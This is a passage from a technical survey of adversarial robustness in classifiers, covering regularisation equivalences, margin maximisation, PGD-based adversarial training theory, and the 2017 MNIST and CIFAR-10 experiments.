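| **Total** | **1.5** | **2.5** | **3.3** |

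The shared budget adds exactly 0.5 × 2 = 1, as the theorem requires. Separate budgets add 1.8, an amount that depends on how many examples lie near the boundary.

The theorem also fails without its condition on the data. If the first signed score were 4, the classifier would be right on all three examples, and the attacker's best use of the shared budget would be to raise the second example's loss to 0.8, but the penalty would still be 1. On separable data, the penalised loss is therefore only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

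Xu, Caramanis and Mannor regard separate budgets as overly conservative, because such budgets allow the worst disturbance to hit every example at once and can make the penalty as large as c times the number of examples. This objection is fair if the disturbance is noise in the training data, but it is weaker for evasion attacks, because attackers who alter photographs after training don't share a budget. The theorem explains why regularised classifiers tend to tolerate disturbance, but it does not guarantee that each new input is protected against disturbances of size up to c.

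It does give a reason to base the penalty on the disturbance. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor suggest splitting the training data in half, treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and choosing the norm and strength of the penalty from the differences between the halves.

Separate budgets can also be equivalent to a penalty, under a different condition. Li and colleagues study the exponential loss, which is e raised to minus the signed score. A perturbation of size ε multiplies this loss by at most exp(ε‖w‖∗), whatever the example. The logarithm of the average worst-case loss is therefore the logarithm of the average ordinary loss plus ε‖w‖∗. They prove that if ε is too large for any linear classifier to withstand every allowed perturbation of the training set, adversarial training has a single finite solution, which is also the solution of ordinary training with a dual-norm penalty of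 some strength. For smaller ε there is no finite solution, because scaling up the weights of a classifier that withstands every allowed perturbation always lowers its loss further.

### Max-margin classifiers

If the training data are separable, a defender can ask for the classifier whose smallest distance to any training input is as large as possible. With b = 0, as in most of this theory, the smallest distance is

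the minimum over the training examples of y(w·x) / ‖w‖∗.

The weights that maximise the smallest distance form the max-margin classifier for the attacker's norm, and the maximum is the margin of the data, γ (gamma). Scaling w doesn't change any distance, so we can scale it until the smallest signed score is 1. The smallest distance is then 1/‖w‖∗, so maximising it means finding the weights with the smallest dual norm that give every example a signed score of at least 1. For ℓ2 this is the classic support vector machine for separable data. In the 100-feature example, A is the max-margin classifier for ℓ∞ and B is the one for ℓ1.

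The margin γ is also the largest attack radius that any linear classifier can withstand on the whole training set. At smaller radii, many classifiers can have perfect robust accuracy on the training data, and the worst-case 0–1 loss does not distinguish between them. For example, A and B both withstand every ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1, although A can withstand attacks of almost five times the radius that B can. Minimising the worst-case 0–1 loss forces the classifier towards the max-margin solution only when the radius approaches γ.

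### What training converges to

With the smoother losses that defenders use in practice, the training algorithm helps determine which of the many perfect classifiers is learned. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that without any attacker or penalty, gradient descent on the logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy) converges in direction to the ℓ2 max-margin classifier. The weights grow forever while their proportions settle very slowly, with an error that shrinks only like one over the logarithm of the number of steps.

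Other algorithms can maximise the distance in other norms. According to a summary in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), the optimiser Adam also converges to the ℓ2 solution if it keeps the small constant that stabilises its steps. Without that constant, it maximises the margin relative to the largest weight, which by the distance formula is the ℓ1 distance.

Adversarial training adds an attacker to this process. At each step, the attacker computes the worst perturbation of every training example for the current weights, and the learner updates the weights on the perturbed examples. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) shows that the number of steps needed for a robust classifier depends heavily on how the learner updates. If the learner may pick any classifier that fits the original data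 and all the adversarial examples so far, the number of rounds needed to guarantee a given ℓ2 margin can grow exponentially with the number of features, even with two training points, because many poor classifiers still fit all the examples. If the learner instead takes gradient steps on the adversarial examples, it reaches a margin of at least ε in a number of steps polynomial in 1/(γ − ε), whereas gradient descent on the original examples can need a number exponential in the same quantity.

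Charles and colleagues guarantee a margin of ε, the radius used in training, rather than the maximum margin γ. Whether training eventually reaches γ depends on the norm. It does under an ℓ2 attack, which subtracts the same ε from every point's ℓ2 distance to the boundary and so leaves the maximum-margin classifier unchanged. Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to this classifier, and that the error shrinks roughly like 1/√T instead of 1/log T if the radius is set close enough to γ for the planned number of steps T.

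*Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* (Salehi and Hassibi, 2020) allows a different ℓ2 radius for each example. With equal radii, the solution is again the ordinary max-margin direction, but only if the radius is below γ. With unequal radii, the boundary moves away from the examples that the attacker can change most. In a simulation where 40% of the examples were perturbed, the resulting classifier made fewer errors on new data than the ordinary max-margin classifier when the perturbations were large, and about as many when they were small.

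Under an ℓ∞ attack, gradient descent and the attacker use different norms. Li and colleagues show that the limit is a compromise, a mixed-norm classifier that maximises

the minimum over the training examples of y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁, among weights with an ℓ2 length of 1.

In the 100-feature example, the solution is to subtract ε from every feature of x, replace negative results with zero, and use the resulting values as the weights.

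| Training radius ε | Weight of the strong feature relative to a weak one | ℓ∞ distance reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 to 1 | 0.238 |
| 0.1 | 9 to 1 | 0.267 |
| 0.15 | 17 to 1 | 0.317 |
| 0.19 | 81 to 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 to just under 1 | weak features unused | 1 |

Training at radius 0.1 produces a classifier that withstands perturbations of up to 0.267, well above the training radius but far below the maximum of 1. The gap closes once ε is large enough to eliminate the weak features. Li and colleagues prove that, in general, the limit has an ℓ∞ margin of at least ε and approaches the ℓ∞ max-margin classifier as ε approaches γ. But a defender rarely knows γ in advance, and setting ε too high can make the classifier useless. In this example, all-zero weights are optimal for any radius above 1, so the classifier can't distinguish between inputs.

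A defender can also remove the mismatch by changing the algorithm. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) analyse steepest descent, a family of methods that generalises gradient descent to other norms. With very small steps and any attack radius below γ, adversarial training by steepest descent in the dual of the attacker's norm reaches the max-margin classifier for the attacker's norm. For ℓ∞ attacks, this method is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest slope at each step. In the example, it would change only the strong feature's weight, so it would reach A even with a tiny radius.

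Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods*, prove bounds on how quickly training approaches its limit. If the steps lengthen as the loss falls, the shortfall in the mixed-norm margin after T steps shrinks like 1/T for ℓp attacks with 1 < p ≤ 2. An accelerated version achieves 1/T² for these attacks and 1/T for larger finite p. Their analysis does not cover ℓ∞, the norm most common in practice.

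Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, fill part of this gap by proving convergence to the mixed-norm classifier for any constant step size. Earlier proofs for ℓ∞ attacks required step sizes that shrink exponentially as the number of features grows, which nobody uses. The error in direction shrinks like ln ln t / ln t after t steps, and they give a two-feature dataset on which the error shrinks no faster. On that dataset the formula gives an error of about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.15 after a billion, so a real training run with constant steps would stop well short of the limit.

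They also find that ℓ∞ adversarial training can behave much worse than ordinary training before it converges. On any fixed dataset that some linear classifier can separate robustly, the worst-case loss eventually falls roughly as 1/t after t steps. But for any number of steps T above a modest minimum, there is a dataset on which the loss at step T is still above a fixed constant, whatever step size the defender picks. The dataset has a single example with one large feature and very many tiny ones. The attack term pushes the tiny features' weights towards zero, but each step overshoots, so the weights keep changing sign. Each overshoot is small, but together they outweigh the progress on the large feature. In ordinary training, by contrast, a well-chosen large step size speeds up convergence. The construction needs 1.6 billion features for T = 100, so it rules out a general guarantee but is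 weak evidence of trouble on typical data.

### Robustness on new inputs

All these margins are measured on training inputs, and a classifier with the largest margin there need not have the highest robust accuracy on new inputs. Tsilivis and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with ℓ∞ attacks, training linear classifiers by gradient descent and by coordinate descent. When every feature mattered and there were no attacks, accuracy fell by about the same amount from training to new data under both methods. With adversarial training on few examples, robust accuracy fell by over 20 percentage points more under gradient descent than under coordinate descent. The difference faded as the radius approached γ, where all the methods lead to the same classifier.

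However, the dual norm is not always the best choice. Tsilivis and colleagues conclude from bounds on the error on new inputs that keeping the ℓ1 norm small helps most against ℓ∞ attacks when only a few features determine the label. If nearly all features matter but each input has only a few non-zero ones, keeping the ℓ2 norm small gives better bounds, even under attack. In their simulations, coordinate descent lost its advantage in such cases.

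Bounds can be loose, so *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) calculates the errors exactly for a simplified setting. The features are independent and normally distributed, and the numbers of features and training examples grow without limit in a fixed ratio. The paper compares penalties added to the worst-case loss and finds that penalising the dual norm of the attack can significantly improve both robust and ordinary accuracy. When data are scarce, the choice of penalty matters more as the perturbations grow.

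## Mathematical results for neural networks: what training on each objective does

Neural networks have no short formulas for the worst-case loss or the minimal distance. Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, note that finding the worst perturbation for a deep network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Training methods therefore use approximations, and theorems about these methods require conditions that real networks only partly meet.

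### Attacking and updating in turn

Adversarial training of a network alternates between attacker and learner, as it does for linear classifiers, but the attacker's search is only approximate. For each batch of training examples, the attacker holds θ fixed and searches the perturbation set around each input for a δ that makes the loss high. The learner then holds every δ fixed and updates θ by one step to lower the loss on the altered inputs. Because θ has changed, the attacker must compute new perturbations for the next batch. Each search step takes about as long as an ordinary training step, so training with a seven-step search takes roughly eight times as long as ordinary training.

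The search that needs the least computation takes a single step. It treats the loss as linear near x, so a perturbation δ raises the loss by about g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input (one slope per pixel). The largest predicted rise within radius ε is ε‖g‖∗, by the definition of the dual norm. Huang and colleagues derive the perturbation that achieves this rise in each norm. With g = (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) and ε = 0.1, the results are as follows.

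| Norm | Rule | Perturbation | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | move every pixel by ε, up or down with the sign of its slope | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| ℓ2 | move along g itself, for a total length of ε | (0.088, −0.044, 0.015) | 0.1 × 0.678 = 0.068 |
| ℓ1 | spend the whole budget on the steepest pixel | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 |

The ℓ∞ rule is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produced the panda example. It gives the largest rise here only because the ℓ∞ ball is the largest of the three. Its perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 0.173, and shrinking it to a length of 0.1 would reduce the predicted rise to 0.058, less than the ℓ2 rule gives. When Huang and colleagues compared attacks of equal ℓ2 length on an ordinary MNIST network, the ℓ2 rule also lowered accuracy much more than the ℓ∞ rule.

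They also tried a one-step version of the distance attack. It uses the linear approximation to estimate the smallest change that would produce each wrong class, then moves towards the closest class. This attack was slightly stronger than the ℓ2 rule but needed about ten times as much computation with ten classes, so they did not use it in training.

A linear approximation is reliable only close to x. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recalculates the slopes after each one. For an ℓ∞ attack, each step replaces δ with

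P(δ + α · sign(g)),

where g is now the gradient at x + δ, α is the step size, and P is the projection, which returns the nearest point in the perturbation set. For the ℓ∞ ball, P cuts every entry back to the range from −ε to ε. For the ℓ2 ball, it shrinks δ to length ε if δ is longer. The attacker also keeps all pixel values between 0 and 1.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and α is 0.04, and PGD starts from δ = 0 with the gradient above. The first step gives (0.04, −0.04, 0.04). If the slope for the third pixel then turns negative, the second step gives (0.08, −0.08, 0). If it then turns positive, the third step gives (0.12, −0.12, 0.04), which the projection cuts back to (0.1, −0.1, 0.04). A single large step would move the third pixel by 0.1, well past the value where the loss is highest.

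Mądry and colleagues start PGD from a random point in the ball. To test how much the starting point matters, they ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the ball, but their losses were almost equal. The loss dipped along the straight line between two of them but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that other attacks that use only gradients will not find much higher losses.

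### Danskin's theorem and the weight update

The weight update holds δ fixed, although the worst perturbation changes whenever θ does. The usual justification is a theorem that John Danskin published in 1967. Let φ(θ) be the largest value of L(θ, δ) over a fixed set S. Suppose S is closed and bounded, and L has a gradient in θ that varies continuously with both θ and δ. If θ moves in a direction h, φ then changes at the rate

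φ′(θ; h) = the largest value of h·∇L(θ, δ) over all the worst perturbations δ,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. If there is only one worst perturbation, δ*, then ∇φ(θ) = ∇L(θ, δ*). A defender who has found δ* can therefore calculate the gradient of the worst-case loss as if δ* were a constant.

For example, let L = θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −1 and 1. When θ is also in this range, the worst perturbation is δ* = θ, so φ(θ) = θ²/2. At θ = 0.5, the slope of φ is 0.5. Holding δ at 0.5 and differentiating L with respect to θ also gives 0.5. The two agree because L is flat in δ at δ*, so a small shift in δ hardly changes the loss.

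Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that real networks do not meet these conditions. Their networks contain ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and max-pooling units, which keep the largest number in a group. Both put kinks in the loss, but Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks take up no volume, so training should never land exactly on one. Huang and colleagues had already proved that a version of the gradient formula holds for all parameter values except a set of zero volume, provided the worst-case loss cannot change arbitrarily fast.

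PGD also finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues point out that a local maximum is the true maximum over a subset S′ of S, so the update lowers the worst loss over S′. This is a weaker guarantee, because the loss may rise elsewhere in S. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that the theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact attack, and justifies the method by its good practical results.

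Even when the attack is exact, a training step can raise the worst-case loss, however small the step is. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a counterexample to a corollary by Mądry and colleagues, which states that a step against the gradient at any worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss. The problem arises when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, both at zero, and two perturbations produce the losses 1 + a + 2b and 1 + a − 2b, which both equal 1. Training on the first perturbation lowers a by t and b by 2t, which lowers the first loss by 5t but raises the second by 3t. The worst-case loss therefore rises by 3t. Lowering only a by t would have reduced both losses by t.

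The remedy Latorre and colleagues propose is to find several adversarial examples for each input and update the weights with the best combination of their gradients, according to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024).

Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties cause the same problem when steps have a fixed size. If b starts at 0.01 instead of zero, the worst-case loss is 1.02, and a step with t = 0.1 raises it to 1.28. Only steps with t below about 0.013 lower it. Training can also create near-ties, since it keeps reducing whichever loss is highest. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the method of Latorre and colleagues was more stable than PGD training and gained robustness faster early in training. However, they report that PGD training still does better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation (a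 common way of rescaling values between layers), and that current theory cannot explain why.

An attack that finds almost the worst perturbation can also mislead the update. In *A stochastic smoothing framework for nonconvex minEmax problems*, Liu, Khan and colleagues (2025) construct a case with two weights in which the gradients at the worst perturbations are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). These can cancel, so the weights are already at a stationary point, where training could stop. Another perturbation has a loss that is lower by an arbitrarily small amount, but its gradient is (0, 1), so an attack that returns it would keep the second weight moving. Liu and colleagues instead average the gradients of many random perturbations, strongly favouring those with high losses. With 1,000 samples and a sharp enough preference for high losses, the average in their example is about (−0.06, 0.006), which is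 close to zero. Liang and colleagues warn of the opposite failure, in which a perturbation that is not the worst gives a zero gradient and training stops too early.

In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) study a linear classifier when attacker and defender take turns making the best response to each other's last move. They prove that this process may never converge, although the game has a unique equilibrium with a robust classifier. This result is compatible with Li and colleagues' convergence proof for linear classifiers because that proof concerns small gradient steps on separable data.

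### The gradient of the distance

Danskin's theorem requires a fixed set of perturbations, so it does not apply to the distance objective, where the set of allowed perturbations changes with θ. Let M(θ, δ) be the negative of the logit margin at the input x + δ, so that M is negative when the classifier is right and zero on the decision boundary. The minimal distance d(θ) is the smallest ‖δ‖ for which M(θ, δ) ≥ 0.

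For a one-dimensional example of the problem, let M = 2δ − θ, with θ > 0 and δ ≥ 0. The classifier errs once δ reaches θ/2, so d = θ/2 and its derivative with respect to θ is 1/2. Holding the nearest error fixed and differentiating its size, |δ|, would wrongly give zero, because |δ| does not contain θ.

Ding and colleagues derive the correct gradient with a Lagrangian, ‖δ‖ + λM(θ, δ), which combines the quantity to minimise with the condition. Let n and m be the gradients of ‖δ‖ and M respectively with respect to δ, both taken at the nearest error δ*. The derivation has three steps.

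1. At δ* the gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to δ is zero, so n + λm = 0. Moving outwards through the boundary increases both ‖δ‖ and M, so λ must be negative.
2. After a small change Δθ in the weights, the nearest error shifts by some Δδ but stays on the boundary, where M is zero. The two effects on M therefore cancel: ∇M·Δθ + m·Δδ = 0.
3. The distance changes by n·Δδ. By step 1 this equals −λm·Δδ, and by step 2 it equals λ∇M·Δθ.

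The gradient of the distance with respect to the weights is therefore

∇d(θ) = λ∇M(θ, δ*), with λ = −(n·m)/(m·m).

In the one-dimensional case, n is 1, m is 2 and the slope of M with respect to θ is −1, so λ = −1/2 and the distance has the correct slope of 1/2. The formula printed in Ding and colleagues' proposition omits the minus sign and would wrongly give a decreasing distance here, but their training method follows the correct direction.

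To increase the distance, the defender has to lower M at the nearest error. Distance training uses almost the same loop as fixed-radius training, but it updates the weights at the nearest point on the boundary instead of the worst point found inside a ball. The size of λ is 1/‖m‖∗, so the attacker's norm again enters through its dual, and the same reduction in M moves the boundary less where M is steep.

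The derivation assumes that the nearest error is unique, that the norm and M both have continuous second derivatives near it, and that a further condition holds which lets the nearest error move smoothly with θ. The ℓ∞ norm and ReLU networks generally fail the smoothness assumption. Ding and colleagues therefore fix the radius at the current distance, so that the nearest error has the largest M in the ball, which is zero. Using a version of Danskin's theorem for non-differentiable functions, they show that some change of the weights lowers this largest M below zero, unless the weights are already at a local minimum of it. After that change, no perturbation within the old distance causes an error, so the distance has grown.

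In training, Ding and colleagues replace the highest wrong score in M with a smooth version, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the wrong scores. The smoothed M is never lower than M and exceeds it by at most ln(K − 1) for K classes, or 2.2 for ten classes. As the perturbation grows, the smoothed M therefore reaches zero no later than M does, so the distance at which it reaches zero never exceeds the true one. Its gradient points in the same direction as that of cross-entropy, so the weight update can use cross-entropy.

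This substitution keeps the right direction for a single input but changes how much each input counts. Ding and colleagues also leave out λ, which varies between inputs, so the combined update for a batch is not exactly the gradient of the average distance. The nearest error is as hard to find as the worst perturbation, and if an attack returns an error farther away than the nearest one, lowering M need not increase the distance. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee finding the nearest error and that fixed-radius training has the same difficulty.

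### What training at a fixed radius does to the distance

The frozen-radius argument also shows how the two objectives are related during training. Ding and colleagues consider an update that lowers the worst M on one input within radius ε. Call the worst value before the update ρ. After the update, a perturbation must be at least as large as before to bring M up to ρ. What this implies for the distance d depends on how ε compares with it:

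- If ε = d, then ρ is zero, so the size needed to reach ρ is the distance itself. The update increases d.
- If ε < d, then ρ is zero or negative. A perturbation reaches ρ no later than it causes an error, so the size needed is a lower bound on d. The update raises this bound.
- If ε > d, then ρ is zero or positive, and the size needed is an upper bound on d. The update raises this bound too, but d itself may fall.

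The difference matters even in one dimension. Let M = δ − 1 before the update, with δ ≥ 0, so the distance is 1.

| Training radius ε | M after the update | Worst M within ε | Size needed to reach the old worst M | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | δ − 1.2 | 0 → −0.2 | 1 → 1.2 | 1 → 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 3(δ − 0.7) | −0.5 → −0.6 | 0.5 → 0.53 | 1 → 0.7 |
| 2 | (δ − 0.6)/2 | 1 → 0.7 | 2 → 2.6 | 1 → 0.6 |

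All three updates lower the worst value within the training radius, yet two of them bring the nearest error closer. At ε = 0.5, the error can move only so close, because the input stays safe against every perturbation up to 0.5. At ε = 2 there is no such limit. The update makes M flatter, so the attacker does less harm with a large perturbation but needs a smaller one to cause an error. The worst-case objective does not distinguish this update from one to M = δ − 1.3, which would also lower the worst value at ε = 2 to 0.7 but would increase the distance to the nearest error to 1.3.

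The smooth version of M has the same gradient direction as cross-entropy. Ding and colleagues conclude that ordinary adversarial training approximately raises a lower bound on the distance as long as ε is no larger than the distance calculated with the smooth version. Most distances are close to zero early in training, so a large ε initially fails this condition for most inputs. This is a reason to start with a small ε and increase it gradually, and to expect that a fixed ε will neglect inputs close to the boundary. Experiments have tested both predictions.

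The theorem applies to one input at a time and assumes that the worst M for that input falls. A real update lowers an average over a batch, which can fall even when the worst M for a particular input rises.

### Higher loss without an error

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object to having the attacker maximise cross-entropy. In ordinary training, cross-entropy is a sensible replacement for the 0–1 loss because, suitably scaled, it is an upper bound on that loss, so making it small makes errors rare. But an attacker who maximises an upper bound may raise it without causing an error.

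Their example compares two possible outputs of a classifier. With ten classes, the first of them correct, it can take these values:

| Perturbation | Softmax values | Answer | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11, 0.09, then 0.1 for each other class | correct | 2.21 |
| B | 0.49, 0.51, then 0 for each other class | wrong | 0.71 |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks A and misses the error at B, so even a perfect solution of the inner problem can make the classifier look robust when it is not. The defender then trains on A instead of B.

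With two classes the problem disappears, because cross-entropy rises whenever the logit margin falls. With more classes, a true worst-case loss below 0.69 still means that no allowed perturbation causes an error. A correct answer requires a softmax value of at least 1/K for the true class, so its loss cannot exceed ln K, and for ten classes a loss above 2.30 proves that an error exists. Between these values, the perturbation with the highest loss may be harmless while another one causes an error. The objection therefore does not undermine the guarantee for inputs whose worst-case loss is very low, but it does apply to ambiguous inputs in this range, which widens as the number of classes grows.

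Robey and colleagues propose giving the two sides different objectives, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The attacker maximises M, and the defender minimises cross-entropy at the perturbation the attacker finds. They prove that if the largest M within the ball is positive, the perturbation that attains it causes an error, and that otherwise no allowed perturbation does, apart from ties. To find the largest M, the attacker runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the best result, which takes nine searches per input for CIFAR-10 and 999 for a task with a thousand classes.

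On robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, this attack matched AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks. Training with it gave about the same robustness as standard methods and avoided robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new inputs falls as training continues. These results support the diagnosis, but the proof still depends on finding the true maximum of M, which is no easier to guarantee for a deep network than finding the maximum of the loss.

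The distance objective is defined in terms of errors, which avoids the mismatch. Approximating the objective can reintroduce the mismatch, for example when a defender uses PGD on cross-entropy to search for the nearest error.

### How a positive radius moves the boundary

Even a perfect solution of the worst-case problem may differ from the most accurate classifier. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2023), in *The geometry of adversarial training in binary classification*, describe the difference exactly for two classes, the 0–1 loss and a classifier that may divide the inputs in any way. An input counts as an adversarial error either if the classifier already mislabels it or if the classifier labels it correctly but the boundary is less than ε away. Therefore

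adversarial risk = ordinary risk + ε × perimeter,

where the perimeter is the share of inputs of the second kind, divided by ε. If a classifier mislabels 3% of inputs and another 5% are right but within ε of the boundary, its adversarial risk is 8%.

The name "perimeter" fits because, for small ε, the inputs near the boundary fill a thin strip, and dividing by ε gives roughly the boundary's length, weighted by how much data lies along it. Adversarial training therefore penalises boundaries that are long or run through regions with a lot of data, much as it penalises the dual norm of the weights in a linear classifier. The identity holds for any distance. Under the Euclidean distance, Bungert and colleagues also prove that some optimal robust classifier has a smooth boundary, even when the most accurate classifier does not.

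The penalty can move the boundary away from its most accurate position. For example, suppose the inputs are numbers, and near zero the density of class 0 is c − 3t and that of class 1 is c + t. The most accurate classifier, the Bayes classifier, switches from class 0 to class 1 at t = 0, where the densities are equal. With an attacker of radius ε, the best boundary is at t = ε/2, where the density of class 0 at t − ε equals the density of class 1 at t + ε. The boundary shifts because the density of class 0 falls faster than that of class 1 rises; if the two rates were equal, it would not move. The shift increases ordinary error by ε²/2, or half a percentage point at ε = 0.1.

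Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, bound how far the boundary can move in general. They compare each class region of the optimal robust classifier with the corresponding region of the Bayes classifier, and measure how far any point in either region can lie from the other. Within any bounded part of the space, this distance is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and at most a constant times ε if it is smooth in a sense suited to the attacker's norm. The result holds for every norm, and their examples indicate that neither rate can be improved. An earlier bound was proportional to ε^(1/(n + 2)) for inputs with n features. For a 784-pixel image and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the earlier bound is about 0.99 and the new ones are 0.1 and 0.01.

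These bounds counter a common argument that robustness and accuracy are incompatible. Morris and colleagues cite a two-class problem from Tsipras and colleagues in which no linear classifier has both low ordinary risk and low adversarial risk. They also cite Nakkiran, who attributed such conflicts to overly simple classifiers. Their theorem supports this explanation because, when classifiers are unrestricted and the radius is small, the optimal robust boundary stays close to the most accurate one.

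The theorem is less reassuring for a real network because it assumes that the densities of the two classes separate at a steady rate near the Bayes boundary, and its constants can grow with the number of features. It also describes the best possible classifier, not the one that PGD training on cross-entropy reaches. Morris and colleagues prove a version for finite training sets, but the number of examples it requires grows at least like (1/ε)^(1.5n), which is more than 10^1000 for MNIST images and ε = 0.1.

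### Worst-case risk over nearby distributions

Adversarial risk also measures the worst expected loss when the data distribution changes slightly. The adversarial risk at ε equals the highest expected loss over all distributions that can be produced from the original by moving each input by at most ε without changing its label, because the worst of these distributions results from moving every input to its own worst perturbation. These distributions form a ball in the ∞-Wasserstein distance, where the distance between two distributions is the longest move needed to turn one into the other. A classifier with low adversarial risk therefore also has low expected loss after natural changes that shift every input by at most ε, such as a small change in a camera's brightness, but not necessarily after a change in how common the classes are.

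Other Wasserstein distances limit the average move instead of the longest one. The attacker can then move some inputs far and leave others alone, as with the shared budget for support vector machines. In the earlier comparison of average distances, classifier A (four inputs at distance 0.5) had a robust accuracy of 100% at ε = 0.3, and B (two at 0.1 and two at 1.5) had 50%. If 0.3 limits only the average move, the attacker moves the inputs closest to an error first. When each input stands for a quarter of a large population, the attacker can cause errors on 60% of the population for A and 67% for B. A's advantage almost vanishes because the attacker can leave some of its inputs in place and move the rest across the boundary.

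When the limit applies to the average distance inputs move, the calculation for each input also changes. Liu and colleagues explain that a penalty on distance replaces the fixed radius, so the inner problem maximises the loss minus a penalty coefficient times a measure of how far the input moves. Such problems can be easier to solve, but Wang, Gao and Xie note that a well-known method of this kind, which limits the average squared distance, works only when the allowed change is small.

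Their own method keeps the fixed radius but makes the attacker spread its choice over the ball, with a penalty for departing from a uniform choice. When both the radius and the weight of the penalty shrink towards zero, and the weight shrinks faster, the objective approaches

ordinary risk + ε × the average of ‖g‖∗,

where g is again the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The added term is the rise in loss that the one-step attack predicts, averaged over the data. If the weight shrinks more slowly than the radius, the added term instead depends on how much the slope of the loss varies across random directions, so the defence focuses less on the single worst direction.

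## Experiments that train against a fixed radius

The theorems do not establish how robust a real network becomes when training combines an approximate attack with cross-entropy. Mądry and colleagues tested this in 2017 on handwritten digits and small photographs. Robust accuracy on the photographs has since risen from about 45% to about 74%. Researchers have largely kept the worst-case objective, and much of the gain has come from more training images and larger networks.

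### The 2017 experiments

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues set the ℓ∞ radius to 0.3 and attacked each training image with 40 PGD steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10, they used a radius of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, and seven steps of 2/255. They then attacked the trained networks directly with several methods, and with perturbations computed on other networks, as a black-box attacker might.

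| Test | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One step (FGSM) | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest white-box PGD | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Strongest attack from another network | 95.4% | 64.2% |

The strongest PGD test took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts on MNIST, and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, the MNIST network reached 99.2% clean accuracy (accuracy without an attack) but only 6.4% accuracy under FGSM. The CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training, about eight percentage points higher than with adversarial training.

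Mądry and colleagues also varied the radius of the test attack. Both networks were at least as accurate at smaller radii as at the training radius. The MNIST network's accuracy fell sharply soon after the radius passed 0.3. This drop is unsurprising because the worst-case objective includes only perturbations in S.

### How well PGD solves the inner problem

PGD kept reaching almost the same loss in the experiment with 100,000 random starts, which covered five test images from each dataset. The adversarially trained network had much lower losses than the ordinary one. Runs typically plateaued after a few steps. The loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training, which suggests that the weight updates worked even though Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply.

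Random starts cannot rule out a rare perturbation with a much higher loss. PGD finds a maximum only if it starts at a point from which the gradients lead to that maximum. If such points fill a millionth of the ball, 100,000 random starts miss all of them about 90% of the time. Fractions this small are common in spaces with many dimensions. A cube half as wide as the MNIST ball in every pixel fills only about 10⁻²³⁶ of the ball's volume.

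A single PGD run can miss errors even when runs from different starting points reach similar losses, because a slightly higher loss can be enough to change the predicted class. On MNIST, 100-step PGD from one start left accuracy at 91.8%, and using 20 starts lowered it to 89.3%.

Attacks of other kinds provide a more independent check. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes one that uses no gradients. Its CIFAR-10 entry for the method of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, less than two points below their own figure. Four other defences from 2019 and 2020 on the same page score below 2%. PGD training therefore produced robustness that held up against later attacks, although a stronger attack could lower the 44.04% figure.

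### Network size and one-step training

Mądry and colleagues started with a very small MNIST network and repeatedly doubled its size. Small networks learned to recognise digits with ordinary training, but after PGD training they gave every image the same label. Larger networks reached a lower worst-case loss. The researchers' explanation is that a simple boundary can separate points, but one that separates the boxes around those points may need many more bends.

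*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had earlier found a similar effect on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. It measured accuracy on attacked images as a fraction of accuracy on clean ones. For networks of twice the normal size, this ratio approached 1 under one-step attacks. However, a network can do well against one-step attacks without being robust.

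Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained with FGSM at a large radius had no resistance to PGD and did poorly on natural images. FGSM produces a very restricted set of perturbations, and the networks learned to handle those in particular. Researchers call this label leaking, because the perturbation depends on the true label and its pattern can reveal that label. At small radii the problem is milder, because the loss is often close to linear within the ball and FGSM finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD.

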